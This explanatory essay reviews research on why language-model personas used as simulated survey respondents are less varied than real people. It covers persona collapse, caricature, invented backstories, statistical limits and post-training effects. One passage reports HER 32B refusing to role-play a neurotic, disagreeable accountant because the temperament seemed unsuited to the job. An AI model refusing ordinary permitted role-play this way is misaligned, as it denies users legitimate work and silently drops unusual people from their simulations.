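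A large *d* also means that the members of each group are alike. Two averages on a five-point scale can be at most 4 points apart, so for a trait with a *d* of 13.7, the standard deviation within the groups can't be above 0.29 points (4 / 13.7). Among a thousand personas with 25 other attributes that distinguish them, those with the same extraversion label, for example, would then score nearly the same on extraversion.

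Following the label loosely does not solve the problem either. MiniMax-M2-Her had a fidelity of only 0.41 to its assigned traits and the lowest coverage of any model tested.

### Moral judgements

In the second task, the models read a personal account of a conflict and rated whether the author or the other people were in the wrong. Qwen3 4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. On average, it used the equivalent of only 1.2 of the five answer options per dilemma. CoSER-Llama 8B, which had the narrowest range on the questionnaire, had the widest here, at 4.3 options. How varied a model's personas are on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how varied they will be on another.

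The persona's politics accounted for at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's judgements. In one example, Qwen3 32B's most conservative and most liberal personas concentrated on the same neutral rating. The groups hardly differ here, which is the opposite of what Pew found.

These results call for caution because no human answers exist for comparison, and people's politics may not predict much about how they judge who was rude to whom at a wedding. The prompt also told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which may have encouraged it to set the persona aside. Politics did not produce the variety in CoSER-Llama's answers, and much of that variety could be random noise.

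### Extra training for role-play

Role-play models are trained to stay in character, but this training can narrow the range of their answers. Two of the study's comparisons isolate its effect. One compares Llama 3.1 8B with CoSER-Llama 8B, the same model after fine-tuning on characters from literature. Fine-tuning lowered coverage of the human range from 0.47 to 0.16 and fidelity to the assigned traits from 0.92 to 0.80. The fine-tuned model used only the answers 1, 3 and 5 on the questionnaire, and 83.7% of its answers were "Neither agree nor disagree".

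Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model, Qwen3 32B, themselves, and its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. They compared it with HER 32B, whose developers had added reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs. HER's personas varied in more ways (a dimension of 6.8 rather than 4.6), but its coverage was only 0.38. The comparison is approximate because Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning only imitates the stage HER went through before reinforcement learning.

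These results show that a model sold for role-play can produce a less varied population than the assistant it came from. But these models learned to play many fictional characters, so the results don't show what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on Denise's own messages.

All eight models had been through post-training, so the study can't show how much of the collapse was already present in the base models. Most have between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and none is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32B model exaggerated traits more than the 4B model did, so greater size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Turning off Qwen3 32B's step-by-step reasoning changed little.

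### When a richer description makes things worse

Xiao and colleagues' personas had 26 attributes, already more detail than "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio". In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as a description grows. They started with only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style and background in turn. For each persona, they averaged the model's internal activations over a fixed set of questions about advertisements, websites and lifestyle, which gave one point per persona in the model's internal space.

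These points moved closer together as the personas became more detailed, though they should have moved apart if detail made personas more distinct. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between them fell from 14.4 for the simplest personas to 5.9 for the most detailed. Two other models showed similar declines. Neither longer prompts nor different phrasing explained the effect.

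Distances inside a model are hard to interpret on their own, because points that lie close together can still lead to different answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore looked at behaviour as well, testing whether the pairs of demographic groups that disagree most in real life also disagree most when a model plays them. The correlations were weak or negative. For opinions on the appeal of websites, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.37, so pairs that disagreed more in reality tended to disagree less in the simulation.

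In a marketing test, personas with only an age and a gender predicted behaviour with an average accuracy of 61.8%. Detailed customer profiles reached 52.7% when a model wrote them and 50.7% when experts did. These profiles describe the buyer a company has in mind, so the added details may be wrong for the people whose behaviour the model is predicting. The experiment did not test true facts about Denise, so it doesn't show that detail itself is harmful.

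### How the personas introduce themselves

Prose gives a model more room to express a persona than a five-point scale does. Xiao and colleagues asked every persona to introduce itself thoroughly in several paragraphs, covering its background, values and worldview. They then searched the introductions for keywords to see which of the persona's attributes were mentioned. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class.

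The figure for gender is probably too high. The keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, and a plain text search would also find those letters at the end of "the". The low figure for class is less of a problem than it looks, because a persona can convey its class by mentioning a job or a neighbourhood. Real people may not mention their social class to someone they have just met either, and the study has no human introductions to compare. Still, a builder who wants a simulated town with rich and poor residents can't assume that stating a resident's class in the prompt will make it noticeable in the text.

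The personas' voices were also unstable. The intra-class correlation, the share of variation due to differences between personas, ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her to 0.51 for Qwen3 4B when averaged over features such as vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. Even in Qwen3 4B, the most consistent model, about half of the variation came from random differences between the three texts by the same persona. Qwen3 4B also relied most heavily on a template. In a sample of 500 of its introductions, only 57% of the opening sentences were unique, and 14% of the introductions shared the same opening once names and numbers were removed.

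The remaining differences often corresponded to demographic attributes. Xiao and colleagues tested which of five attributes (politics, gender, country, class and age) best predicted each of five features of the writing. Gender was the best predictor in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, it accounted for 96% of what the five attributes together explained about first-person pronoun use.

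Some self-introductions were never written because the model refused to play the persona. HER 32B refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, partly because such a temperament "might not align with a stable accounting career". Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles because some accountants are neurotic and disagreeable. A developer who counts only the successful outputs would not notice that the unusual people were missing.

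### Detailed and coarse personas in creative writing

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested the common belief that detailed personas make a model's prose more varied. They took 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection written by language models. Each persona had a detailed version, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse version, shortened to "a PR manager". Two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, answered every prompt as every persona, and also with no persona.

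One measure was the compression ratio, the size of a text file divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. The human answers to the same prompts had a ratio of 2.51.

| Compression ratio | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.27 |
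| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Personas made the wording slightly more varied, but adding more detail to them made almost no further difference. Telling Llama to keep its answer about as short as the human one had a larger effect than giving it a persona. Personas did not improve either model's score on a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning. They also made DeepSeek's answers more uniform in length.

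Kambhatla and colleagues then compared DeepSeek's answers as the detailed personas with its answers as the coarse ones. The average similarity between the answers was 0.79, where 1 means that the vector representations of two texts point in the same direction. Similarity was higher for longer prompts, which suggests that detailed task instructions reduce the persona's influence.

This evidence is indirect for someone who wants to imitate Denise. Each score in the table covers answers to 100 different prompts, so most of the variety comes from the subjects rather than the speakers. A better test would give one prompt to 100 personas and measure how much their answers differ. The personas were also invented, so there was no real PR manager's writing to compare the output with. Finally, the scores measure varied wording rather than a personal voice, so a model that opened every text with a random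 dictionary word would also score well.

### When the persona explains almost everything

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) got a much more favourable result in *Stable Personas*. They gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder) symptoms, and added a control condition with no persona. Each model wrote a first-person account of a working day and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire, with 50 runs for each combination of persona and prompt wording. Three language models then rated the accounts for symptoms without seeing the persona.

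On a scale from 0 to 36, the average self-reported scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the self-reports and 89.5% in the automatic ratings of the stories. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt had little effect. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the stories, and their average scores agreed closely with those of the automatic raters.

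This is strong evidence that a short description can steer a model reliably, and it holds for larger models than most of those Xiao and colleagues tested. But the share of variance that the persona explains depends on how far apart the researchers set the personas. The averages and standard deviations from the same experiment imply that the persona would explain about 17% of the variance in self-reports if only the moderate persona and the no-persona control (18.5 and 14.7) were compared. The share would be smaller because these two conditions are closer together, as most pairs of real people are, not because the models were less stable.

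The experiment also used only three personas. All the runs with high symptoms describe the same person, so the differences between those runs come from the model, the wording and chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could tell apart two people with equally severe symptoms, one who loses keys and one who interrupts colleagues.

In a second experiment, the models held an 18-turn conversation with a neutral listener. The symptoms they reported on a questionnaire barely changed between turn 6 and turn 18, but ratings of the symptoms they showed in conversation fell by 3.5 points for the high persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. For the high persona, the drop was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

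### What models report and what they do

The fading persona points to a wider problem with evaluating personas only by questionnaire, as many evaluations do. With no persona, the models in the ADHD experiment rated their own symptoms at 14.7 points out of 36, while the raters found only 2.2 points' worth in their stories.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models. The models played a card game involving risk, faced pressure to agree with others, stated their confidence in their answers, and did a word-association test for implicit bias. Before each task, they filled in either a Big Five questionnaire or one about their attitudes and intentions for that task.

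The Big Five scores did not predict behaviour, even when the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation. That alone is weak evidence against the models, since broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour in people either. Answers to the task-specific questionnaire predicted behaviour better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on the three tasks other than implicit bias, which is within the range for humans.

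But the questionnaire answers were still in the models' context while they did the task. When the task came in a new conversation, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for most models, most sharply for the tendency to give in to others. Persona prompts made the answers more consistent across conversations but did not make the behaviour match them.

A simulated Denise could therefore say in every questionnaire that she stands up to managers and still give way to one in a simulated meeting. This may not matter to someone who needs only her survey answers, but anyone who needs her as a negotiating partner has to test how she negotiates, in a new conversation and over many turns.

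### Types and individuals

These results suggest that short descriptions can separate types of people but not the individuals within a type, partly because people with the same description necessarily get the same prompt. How much is lost depends on how much of the variation between people is within types. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.44 between real answers and the typical answer for a profile. Squaring that gives the share of the variation that the profile accounts for, about 19%. The rest comes from differences between people with the same profile and from noise in their answers, even though those profiles were far more detailed than a typical persona prompt.

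The first half holds mainly when the prompt names what the test measures. A model told that a persona is highly neurotic gives it a high neuroticism score, and one told about severe ADHD symptoms writes about a chaotic day. When the model has to infer how a type of person would answer a question the description doesn't cover, the results are mixed. Pew found exaggerated differences between groups, but in the persona-collapse study a persona's politics made almost no difference to its moral judgements.

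A high correlation across people can hide this limit. Suppose three nurses answer a question with 5, 6 and 7, and three hospital managers answer it with 1, 2 and 3. A model gives 6 for every nurse and 2 for every manager. The model's answers correlate with the real ones at 0.93 across the six people, although it has no information about them except their jobs.

Builders can detect this by calculating the correlation within each group of people who share a description. In the example, the model's answers don't vary within either group, so it scores zero in both. If the twins of Denise and similar nurses do no better than chance within their group, the model has learned what those nurses tend to think but not how Denise differs from them.

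## What a short description leaves out, and how the model fills the gap

Simulated people sound alike partly because of a fault in current models, which better training could reduce. Some sameness would remain even with a perfect model, because the description doesn't contain the facts that distinguish one person from another. How much remains depends on how much of the variation in people's answers the description explains.

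### The limit on a perfect model

The argument has three premises:

1. The model has no information about the person except the description. Its answer can depend on the description and on chance, but on nothing else.
2. People who fit the same description give different answers. On most questions, they vary more within groups than the averages of the groups vary.
3. The best single guess for someone known only as a member of a group is the group's average. A guess that misses the average by *a* has an expected squared error equal to the variance within the group plus *a*², which is smallest when *a* is zero.

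A perfect predictor would therefore give the same answer for everyone with the same description. The best guess becomes the group's median if the score is the average absolute error, or the group's most common answer if only exact matches count, but it is still the same for Denise and Carol.

The law of total variance shows how much is lost:

Var(*h*) = Var(E[*h* | *d*]) + E[Var(*h* | *d*)]

Here *h* is a person's answer and *d* is the description. The first term on the right is the variation between group averages, and the second is the average variation within groups. The first term divided by the total is *R*², the share of the variation that the description explains.

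Suppose the description explains 10% of the variance in people's answers. If the predictor gives everyone their group's average, the standard deviation of its answers is √0.10 (about 32%) of that of the real answers. The correlation between its answers and the real ones is also √0.10 (about 0.32), and no predictor that uses only the description can do better.

A builder could restore the variety by drawing each simulated answer at random from the group's real answers. The simulated answers would then vary as much as real ones, but their correlation with each person's own answers would fall to 0.10, because the drawn answer and the person's own share only the group. Multiplying each group's distance from the overall average by 3.2 also restores the spread and keeps the correlation at 0.32, but it turns modest differences between groups into huge ones.

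| What the predictor gives each person | Spread ratio | Correlation across people | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average | 0 | None | 1.00 |
| The group's average | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| A random answer from the group | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| The group's average, exaggerated 3.2 times | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.37 |

Errors are given as multiples of the variance of people's answers. Random draws suit a pollster who needs a realistic spread of answers, but they predict individuals less accurately than giving everyone the overall average does. Within any one group, none of the four methods ranks people better than chance.

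An added fact helps only to the extent that it predicts the answer, so making every prompt unique doesn't get around the limit. Denise's locker number, for example, would distinguish her prompt from Carol's, but nobody could work out her view of the staffing law from it.

If inconsistency in people's own answers makes up 20% of all variation, a description that explains 10% of the total explains 12.5% of the stable differences between people. That still leaves most of the difference between Denise and Carol unexplained.

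### How much descriptions explain

The 10% in the example is realistic for many questions of judgement. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used a regression to separate the effect of the text from that of the reader's demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes or habits. These characteristics explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation in the ratings. In a survey of the 2012 US presidential election, characteristics that included political attitudes explained 72% of the variation in votes.

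The published figures for the ratings include variation between texts, since nearly everyone rates a threat as more toxic than a recipe. Correlation across people is calculated for one text at a time, so it excludes that variation. With it removed, the readers' characteristics account for roughly 1% to 15% of the variation among people who rate the same text. The highest possible correlation is therefore between 0.10 and 0.38, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.85 for the vote.

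The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because the regression ignored combinations of characteristics and assumed that each characteristic shifts ratings in the same direction for every text. If conservatives find one joke more offensive than liberals do and another less offensive, the regression counts that difference as unexplained.

Hu and Collier then tested how much of the available information models use. Models answered 21 questions from the election survey in place of 600 respondents, using two different sets of the respondents' characteristics. One of the best models, with 70 billion parameters, captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. But when the regression explained less than 10% of the variance in the answers, even the best models captured almost none of it. These models date from 2023, so newer ones may use a description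 better. But the limit depends on people's answers and the facts in the prompt, so it stays the same when the model improves.

An improvement after adding a persona may also have little to do with the person. On one toxicity dataset, Llama 2 70B explained 17% of the variance without the reader's characteristics in the prompt and 40% with them. The characteristics themselves accounted for only about 3%, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The longer prompt may have made the task clearer to the model, which had no post-training. A builder can check for this by giving the model a description of the wrong person and seeing whether the gain disappears.

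### When a few facts help

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of a description depends on how much people disagree. They chose 20 questions from each of four surveys from the United States and Germany, 10 on which respondents disagreed most and 10 on which they disagreed least. Six Qwen and Llama models answered in place of every respondent, either with five facts about that person or with none.

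Personas helped the models match the real distribution of answers on divisive questions, but made the match worse on questions where most people agreed. This fits the researchers' explanation that a model's default response tends towards the majority view. When nearly everyone holds that view, a persona can only move the model's answers away from it.

The choice of facts mattered too. Personas did better when a simple statistical method picked the five survey answers that correlated most strongly with the target question than when a language model picked the facts it judged important. The language models' picks also varied from run to run, especially with smaller models. So for a question about the staffing law, Denise's opinion of trade unions may help more than her age and home state together. But the statistical method needs real answers to the target question or a similar one, and the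 persona's builder still has to find out what Denise thinks of unions.

These scores compare whole distributions, so they don't show whether each persona matched its own respondent. Answers drawn at random from the right group would score well on this test, even though their correlation in the example above was only 0.10.

### Typical views and outsiders' views

A description leaves most of an answer open, and the model often fills the gap with the typical view of the person's group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants on open-ended questions about subjects such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in American society. The models wrote as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, giving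 100 answers per group for each question.

On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of the group's real members. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick less likely words more often, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but its answers became partly incoherent and still varied less in meaning than people's. Random word choices don't supply the different experiences that lead members of a group to disagree.

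Post-training is a more likely cause of the flattening than the training objective, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame. The objective rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually comes next. Their explanation is incomplete, because this objective alone should preserve disagreement. If 60 of 100 nurses favour a law, the model does best by giving "in favour" a probability of 60%. At 99%, its average loss would be almost three times as high (1.85 instead of 0.67), because it would have given the view of the other 40 a probability of only 1%.

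Models may also fill the gap with what outsiders think of a group. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a passage that mentions "a blind person" may well be by someone who can see. To test for this, the researchers also collected answers from people imitating groups they didn't belong to. They compared the four models' answers with these imitations and with real members' answers, using six measures for each model. On the question of what life is like for the group, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true of their answers as a white person in 23 of 24.

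When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. Real people with impaired vision have opinions on immigration that have nothing to do with eyesight. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it more positively, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers. The study didn't include occupations, but a nurse persona could have the same problem, since people who aren't nurses, such as patients, relatives and scriptwriters, also write about them.

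### Caricature

The answer about the border is a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as an answer that can be distinguished from a neutral one and that exaggerates the features that set the persona apart. A nurse persona can mention hospitals when asked about hospitals without being a caricature, but it probably is one if it turns a question about cars into a speech about caring for patients.

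To measure caricature in that example, a researcher would need three sets of texts: a neutral "person" on cars, the nurse on cars, and the nurse with no set topic. A classifier checks whether it can tell the nurse's texts about cars from the neutral ones. If it can, the researcher calculates

exaggeration = [*s*(nurse on cars) − *s*(person on cars)] / [*s*(nurse, no topic) − *s*(person on cars)]

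where *s* is the average similarity of the texts to an axis that runs from the words typical of the topic to the words typical of the persona. A score near 0 means that the nurse writes about cars much as anyone would. A score near 1 means that the text reads as if nobody had mentioned cars.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas. In simulated online comments, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated, and "man" and "woman" were the least. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions, so a builder can reduce it by asking about something specific.

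A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low even though one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner. The method also doesn't compare the comments with human texts, so it can't show how often real people bring up their identity when discussing an unrelated topic.

### How people describe themselves

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. The researchers asked 126 Americans six open questions, including what an average day looks like and which values guide their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing the role of each participant. The shortest prompts gave only the person's race, and the longest added age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

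Participants of every race used much the same everyday words, such as "work", "people", "time" and "like". The models wrote about "heritage" and "resilience", gave Hispanic personas an "abuela" (grandmother) and linked Black personas to Atlanta and jazz. The personas were also more cheerful than the participants. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.81 for the Hispanic personas and 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

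| | Models, race only | Models, full profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of meaning | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| Separation between racial groups | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The first row measures how much the texts differ from each other in meaning. The second row, called novelty, compares the variety within each racial group with the variety in the whole collection. Novelty is high when each group's texts keep to their own themes. The models' texts therefore varied too little overall and differed too much by race.

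Adding five more facts about each person closed only about a third of the gap in diversity and 40% of the gap in separation. With race-only prompts, some groups also lost more variety than others. The diversity score was 1.68 for white personas, 1.11 for Asian personas and 1.10 for Native American personas, while real people in all three groups scored between 1.86 and 1.92. A builder who checks only the overall variety of a simulated population could miss these differences between groups.

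The comparison is somewhat uneven because the prompts stated each persona's race before asking the questions, while the survey asked people to describe themselves without drawing attention to race. That reminder may explain some of the difference. But persona prompts always draw attention to the traits they list. Because the model has only a few labels to draw on rather than a whole life, each label probably influences its text much more than the same fact influences a person's own writing.

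### Why a longer biography doesn't help

A builder might try to solve the problem by having a language model expand Denise's description into a page about two sons, a mortgage and a grudge against a former manager. But none of these details comes from Denise, and the model was equally likely to write the same page for Carol. In the notation of information theory,

*I*(*h*; *b* | *d*) = 0

where *I* is the information that the biography *b* gives about the person's answer *h* once the description *d* is known. The highest possible correlation in the earlier example stays at 0.32, whether the biography runs to one page or a hundred. Swapping the biographies of Denise and Carol would make no difference to the expected accuracy.

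An invented biography works like a random draw from the group, so it adds no information about Denise. Its advantage over drawing each answer separately is that the same invented life applies to every question. A persona who grew up poor can answer consistently about welfare, debt and food prices, while separate draws could combine views that few real people hold together. This matters in a simulated population, where opinions should go together as they do among real people.

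In practice, models often fill the gap with details drawn from the wrong distribution. Li and colleagues, whose simulated electorate drifted left as models added more detail, found that the longer descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and largely left out hardship. More invented detail also made the personas more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one, and the film *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

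The researchers also had each model answer as personas written by other models. The political drift persisted across these combinations, so changing the answering model is unlikely to correct a biased set of biographies. A builder would need to compare the invented details with real data before using them, for example by checking whether the personas are in debt or have lost a job about as often as real people.

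### Backstories from base models

Base models write less cheerful life stories. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 first-person life stories for *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* by prompting base models with open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". In one, the narrator remembers going to school hungry and having a mother who spent the narrator's whole allowance on red roses. Assistants gave short, vague answers to similar prompts.

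These backstories belong to nobody, so the researchers had to match them to survey respondents. They asked each simulated narrator demographic questions several times and recorded how often it gave each answer. The match between respondent *i* and backstory *j* is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

*w*(*i*, *j*) = Π *P*(trait *l* of backstory *j* = trait *l* of respondent *i*)

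If a backstory's narrator answers "woman" 90% of the time, "aged 45 to 54" 60% of the time and "Republican" 50% of the time, the backstory's match with Denise on these traits is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. In the "greedy" version of the method, each respondent gets the backstory with the highest match, and several respondents can share the same one. The model then answers the survey with the backstory and the respondent's demographics in its prompt.

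Moon and colleagues tested this on three Pew surveys, about food and medicine, politics, and artificial intelligence. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers, where lower is better. The plain biography lists the respondent's traits. The last row compares two random halves of the human sample.

| | Llama 3 70B: food, politics, AI | Mixtral 8x22B: food, politics, AI |
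|---|---|---|
| Plain biography | 0.254, 0.348, 0.296 | 0.260, 0.359, 0.237 |
| Backstory written from the person's demographics | 0.244, 0.419, 0.302 | 0.236, 0.378, 0.215 |
| Open backstory, greedy matching | 0.227, 0.313, 0.288 | 0.247, 0.392, 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057, 0.091, 0.081 | 0.057, 0.091, 0.081 |

Open backstories beat the plain biography on all three surveys with Llama, but on only one with Mixtral. Even the best result for each survey differs from the real answers more than twice as much as two halves of the human sample differ from each other. The paper's headline improvements are 18% in matching answers and 27% in consistency, but in the results these figures compare well-matched backstories with randomly matched ones, not with a plain biography.

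Most builders would use the method in the second row, which is to give the model the person's demographics and have it write a life story that fits them. This method beat the plain biography in three of the six comparisons, which is no better than chance.

None of these tests checked whether a backstory helped predict the answers of the respondent it was matched to. The formula above gives no reason to expect that it would, since a narrator's hungry childhood is not evidence that the matched respondent had one. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the method to longer, interview-style backstories and uses a model to check them for consistency, but the backstories are still about invented people.

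The source of the details matters. In *Synthia* (2025), a model also wrote personas' life stories, but it based each one on a real user's posts on the social network Bluesky. Such a story can contain information about the user that a demographic description lacks, although the model may still misread the posts or invent details.

### Generators built for variety

Some developers want their personas to be as varied as possible. A company testing an app, for instance, wants to find the unusual customer whom the app will fail. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) designed a system for this purpose at Google DeepMind. Their stated aim in *Persona Generators* is to cover the range of possible traits and opinions, not to match specific individuals.

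The generator is a program with two stages. It first takes a setting, such as customers of a food-delivery app, and two or three ways in which people might differ, and decides where each persona stands on each difference. A language model then expands each persona's positions into a full description. To improve the program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best. They scored each version by having 25 personas at a time fill in questionnaires and measuring how spread out the answers were.

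The researchers then compared 100 personas from each of several methods with 1,000 real people on a Big Five questionnaire that they had not used in the optimization.

| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| Name only | 28.1% |
| Invented formative memories | 44.0% |
| US demographic statistics | 51.5% |
| A generator rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 to increase diversity | 54.1% |
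| The evolved generator | 62.9% |
| Other real people | 91.1% |

The evolved generator covered more of the human range than personas based on real demographic statistics. The extra variety didn't consist of absurd characters, since 98% of the generator's personas fell within the human range. Under-dispersion can therefore be partly corrected without any data about individuals, though the generator's coverage still fell well short of that of a sample of real people.

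It also did well in a test of a fictional meal-delivery service, where its personas raised 77% of all the problems that the different methods found, compared with 62% for the personas with formative memories. These problems included the lack of space in shared fridges and the needs of older customers who order by landline. Personas from the generator that Claude had rewritten raised 74%. The difference between 74% and 77% is within the margin of error, so a builder may get much of the benefit without a long search.

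This variety adds no truth about anyone because it doesn't come from observing people. Most of the best generators placed personas on each scale using a sequence of numbers designed to fill a space evenly, so whether a persona is frugal or extravagant depends on the next number in the sequence. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found something similar with much cruder prompts. In three of their four models, random personas, with details such as a cat named George, tended to produce the widest range of responses. In the fourth, star signs and Myers-Briggs personality types did well.

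A large and varied population may even include one persona who answers much like Denise and another who answers like Carol. The builder could find them by comparing the personas' answers with answers the two women have actually given. The information about Denise would then come from her own answers, and without them the builder can't tell which of the thousand invented nurses answers like her.

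## How training pulls every persona towards one default

Even a perfect model would give Denise and Carol the same answer if it knew only the description they share. Current models also show less variety than they should. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fewer than half assessed how much the simulated people varied, and most of those found less variation than among real people.

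Post-training may make personas sound alike because it teaches a model one preferred way of responding, which can affect every persona the model plays. Comparisons with base models show how much of the sameness post-training explains.

### How rewards change a model's answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, preference training, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. Many models then go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

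Developers don't simply maximise the reward in preference training, because the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, or from another earlier version:

average reward − *β* × KL(*p*_new ‖ *p*_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both versions give every answer the same probability, and grows as they move apart. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

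*p*_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_base(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

Here *r* is the reward, and ∝ means that the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to 1. If all answers get the same reward, the last factor is the same for all of them, and the trained model keeps the base model's probabilities. Training therefore narrows the distribution only if some answers get a higher reward than others.

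A reward that ignores the persona can make different personas answer alike. Suppose a base model answers a question about the staffing law with "in favour", "it depends" or "against", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for a nurse, and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 for a hospital manager. Raters like balanced answers, so "it depends" earns a bonus of 3*β* for both personas. This multiplies its probability by *e*³, or about 20, before rescaling. The nurse's probabilities become 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03, and the manager's become 0.03, 0.90 and 0.07. The two personas now give the same answer most of the time, although the model still has information that separates them.

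### When raters prefer typical text

Raters may also reward an answer simply for being typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to findings in psychology that people like familiar text and tend to believe text that is easy to read. They write the reward as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + *α* log *p*_base(*y* | *x*)

where *r*_true is the real quality of the answer and *α* is the strength of the bias. A constant for each prompt can be left out because it cancels. Putting this reward into the previous formula gives

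*p*_new(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_base(*y* | *x*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

If raters favour typical text, *α* is positive and the power is above 1. This sharpens the distribution, making likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. When *α* equals *β*, the power is 2. For three equally good answers with base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

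*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs in which both answers respond to the same prompt and have the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that a base model assigned the higher probability. The estimated strength of this tendency, *α*, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

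These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it, but training on that preference would still sharpen the model.

### Why sharpening both merges and separates people

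Sharpening affects each persona's distribution separately, so its effect on the differences between personas depends on their starting distributions. The table shows the probability that each of three invented personas favours the staffing law.

| Persona | Base model | Power 2 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic nurse | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Republican nurse | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Hospital manager | 45% | 40% | 12% |

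In the base model, each persona is 15 points from the next, and at power 2 both gaps widen. At power 10, the two nurses are almost identical because "in favour" is the most likely answer for both, while the Republican nurse and the manager are 86 points apart. The same mechanism can therefore produce both errors that Pew found in digital twins: exaggerated differences between groups and near-unanimity on some questions.

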